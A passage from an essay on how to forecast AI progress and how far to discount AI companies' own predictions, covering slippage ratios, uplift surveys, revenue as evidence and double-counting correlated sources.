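| Who decides? | A named survey firm with no stake in the answer |
| What should we see on the way? | 250 companies by the end of June |

Speakers seldom give a probability, so the forecaster usually has to assume one and state the assumption. Greenblatt assumed 50% for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. It is also worth asking the company whether it accepts the rewritten forecast. If the company rejects it without offering another, it probably didn't mean anything very definite.

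In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt also gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, though he wished it had made more precise ones and some for earlier dates. That seems fair, because if forecasters criticise only the companies that name dates, companies will learn not to name them.

### What forecasters do

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, explains its reasoning in more detail than most. It previously used METR's measurements of time horizons to predict when AI would automate programming. In August 2026 it added developers' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would.

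In the simplest model, the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that programming would count as automated at an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the model's date for automated programming is May 2028.

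Kokotajlo's inputs were well below what Anthropic's staff had reported. In an April survey, they put their uplift at about 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. After allowing for one unusually good model, that implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. Starting from 4 in August, the same formula gives about May 2027, so Kokotajlo's caution about the company's figures moved the date by roughly a year. (He also had other evidence, including a METR study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part.)

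Lifland and colleagues accepted that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but noted that this matters less for the growth rate. Between the two surveys, the reported gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff always report triple the true gain, the true gain rose from about 0.08 to 1, which is still twelvefold. So a forecaster who distrusts a company's figures can still learn from how fast they change, unless the exaggeration is growing too. It might be growing, because staff who have spent months using an impressive new model could easily become more enthusiastic as well as more productive.

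METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. It implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

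A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast or to doubt the measurement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain. Lifland and colleagues accepted that their hurried post might contain modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

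Other forecasters correct for bias less visibly. Sentinel, a group that watches for signs of global catastrophe, searches millions of news items and discusses the important ones with a team of skilled forecasters. Any correction for a company's interests happens in that discussion. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

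On Metaculus, each forecaster decides how far to trust the companies, and the site combines their forecasts. The forecasts use a written definition of AGI with four conditions, so a company can't declare success by changing what the word means. According to 80,000 Hours, though, the definition is too strict because it requires robotic skills, and too loose because it doesn't require AI to work alone for long periods or have new scientific ideas.

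### Does anyone publish a discount?

No forecasting group seems to publish a formula for adjusting a statement according to who made it. The closest thing is a rule of thumb from Benjamin Todd, who reviewed expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored various groups against 18 months of results and concluded that reading AI company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

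That is a slippage ratio between 1 and 3, close to the range for most of the technical forecasts whose dates have passed. But it is based on a short period of very fast progress. It is also almost useless for distant dates, since a forecast of "five years" could then mean anything from five to 15.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, use a different correction, which doesn't require waiting for a deadline. They compared how fast various measures of AI were moving with the pace in their own scenario. The measures were moving about 65% as fast in February and about 75% as fast by July. Dividing 1 by these figures gives slippage ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3.

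Anyone can adjust a company's forecast by comparing it with the progress made so far. Suppose a company says its models' time horizon will rise from 10 hours to 40 within a year, which is two doublings. At a steady rate, it should reach 20 hours after six months, but it has reached only 16. That is about 0.68 of a doubling instead of one, so the full rise will probably take about 18 months instead of 12.

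### Revenue instead of words

Forecasters can partly substitute customers' spending for a company's statements. It costs a chief executive nothing to call a model brilliant, but a customer who pays for it every month presumably finds it useful. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the index was rising by about 15 points a year.

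By that rule, the 144% growth in Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter corresponds to 5.8 points, and the 47% growth in the third to 2.5. The total is 8.3 points in six months, slightly above the usual rate. This doesn't confirm the rule, because the quarterly figures vary too much to mean much and the rule came partly from Anthropic's own revenue.

Revenue would also grow if a company shifted computing power from research to customers or raised its prices. To forecast from revenue, Lifland and colleagues also had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when AI could automate programming, so they gave uplift more weight.

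Pay-per-token revenue is better evidence of what customers think of the current model than revenue from long contracts, because customers who pay by the token can stop at any time. A business that signed a two-year contract may have done so because a salesperson promised that the next model would be excellent. In that case, its payments are partly a result of the developer's forecasts and can't be used to check them.

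Forecasters were too cautious about revenue as well as capability. Todd notes that superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 forecast that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of the year may turn out too high.

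### Counting the same evidence twice

In August the AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign", though they admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already thought. A less obvious problem is that all three methods drew heavily on one company, Anthropic. Its models had some of the longest time horizons, its staff reported the uplift, and it had the most revenue.

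Their November update has the same weakness. One method extended the recent rate of AI progress, another extended self-reported uplift, and a third extended a graph from Anthropic showing how much of its research Claude was doing. They gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate also came from Anthropic's records. If those records are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together.

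In the earlier example, suppose that five employees of the same company each say "12 months". Their honest errors are independent, so averaging the statements cuts the variance of those errors from 36 to 36/5 = 7.2. But they share the company's bias, and its variance stays at 64. The total variance is 71.2, down from 100 for a single statement.

| | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 28 months | 7.7 months |
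| Five employees, allowing for their shared bias | 27 months | 6.9 months |
| Five employees, wrongly treated as independent | 24 months | 4.2 months |

Statements from four more people add little information, but a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence will be much too confident. The same is true of five news articles about one interview, or five forecasting groups that have all read METR's report.

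A forecaster's starting estimate may already include the company's view. If a 36-month estimate comes from Metaculus, and forecasters there had heard the company say 12 months, adjusting towards 12 counts the company's statement twice. It is better to start from a forecast made before the statement, or to ask what each forecaster relied on.

Pieces of evidence from one company can sometimes still support each other. Cotra estimated that AI would have to make researchers roughly 10 times as fast to double the overall speed of progress. Speeding up researchers alone has a limited effect because they also need computing power for experiments, and useful ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff said they were about 12 times as fast, and Cotra was struck by how well the two figures matched.

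The benchmark scores and the staff's answers could be wrong for different reasons, so their agreement is some evidence. But Cotra said the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10, and many survey results would have seemed to match a range that wide.

### Does discounting make forecasts late?

The main objection to discounting AI developers' forecasts is that people have done so for years and have mostly ended up expecting too little. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and when he did so in July 2025, Marcus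 called his forecast "pure fantasy".

On 20 April 2026, 13 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a survey began asking forecasters for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters would probably have given higher numbers if they had taken Anthropic's claims more seriously, even though those claims were about hacking, not task length.

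In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about November's changes, asking whether people really needed METR "in order to believe the things that Anthropic and OpenAI are saying". In an earlier post, he pointed out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which was already more than Greenblatt had expected for the year.

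I think Mowshowitz is partly right, but a forecaster should change their forecast more when an outside inspector confirms a claim than when a company makes it. In the first worked example, the interview raised the probability from 30% to 39%. If an inspection provides enough evidence to raise it to 72%, most of the total increase comes from the inspection, even for someone who took the company seriously from the start. Forecasters who didn't update at all on the company's word made a mistake, but correcting it explains only a small part of their jump in November.

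Distrust of companies doesn't seem to be the main reason forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd's forecasts were too low mostly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Outside forecasters aren't all sceptics either. Epoch AI described the respondents to one survey about progress in 2025 as mostly junior, with fairly short timelines.

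Old slippage ratios can mislead when progress speeds up. Suppose a company used to take twice as long as it promised, and AI progress has since doubled in speed. The company now promises a result in 12 months, so the old ratio gives 24. If the company based its date on the old speed, work that would once have taken 24 months will now take 12, and the company will be on time. If it already allowed for faster progress, 24 months is still the better forecast. Companies rarely explain which speed they assumed, but forecasters can easily ask them.
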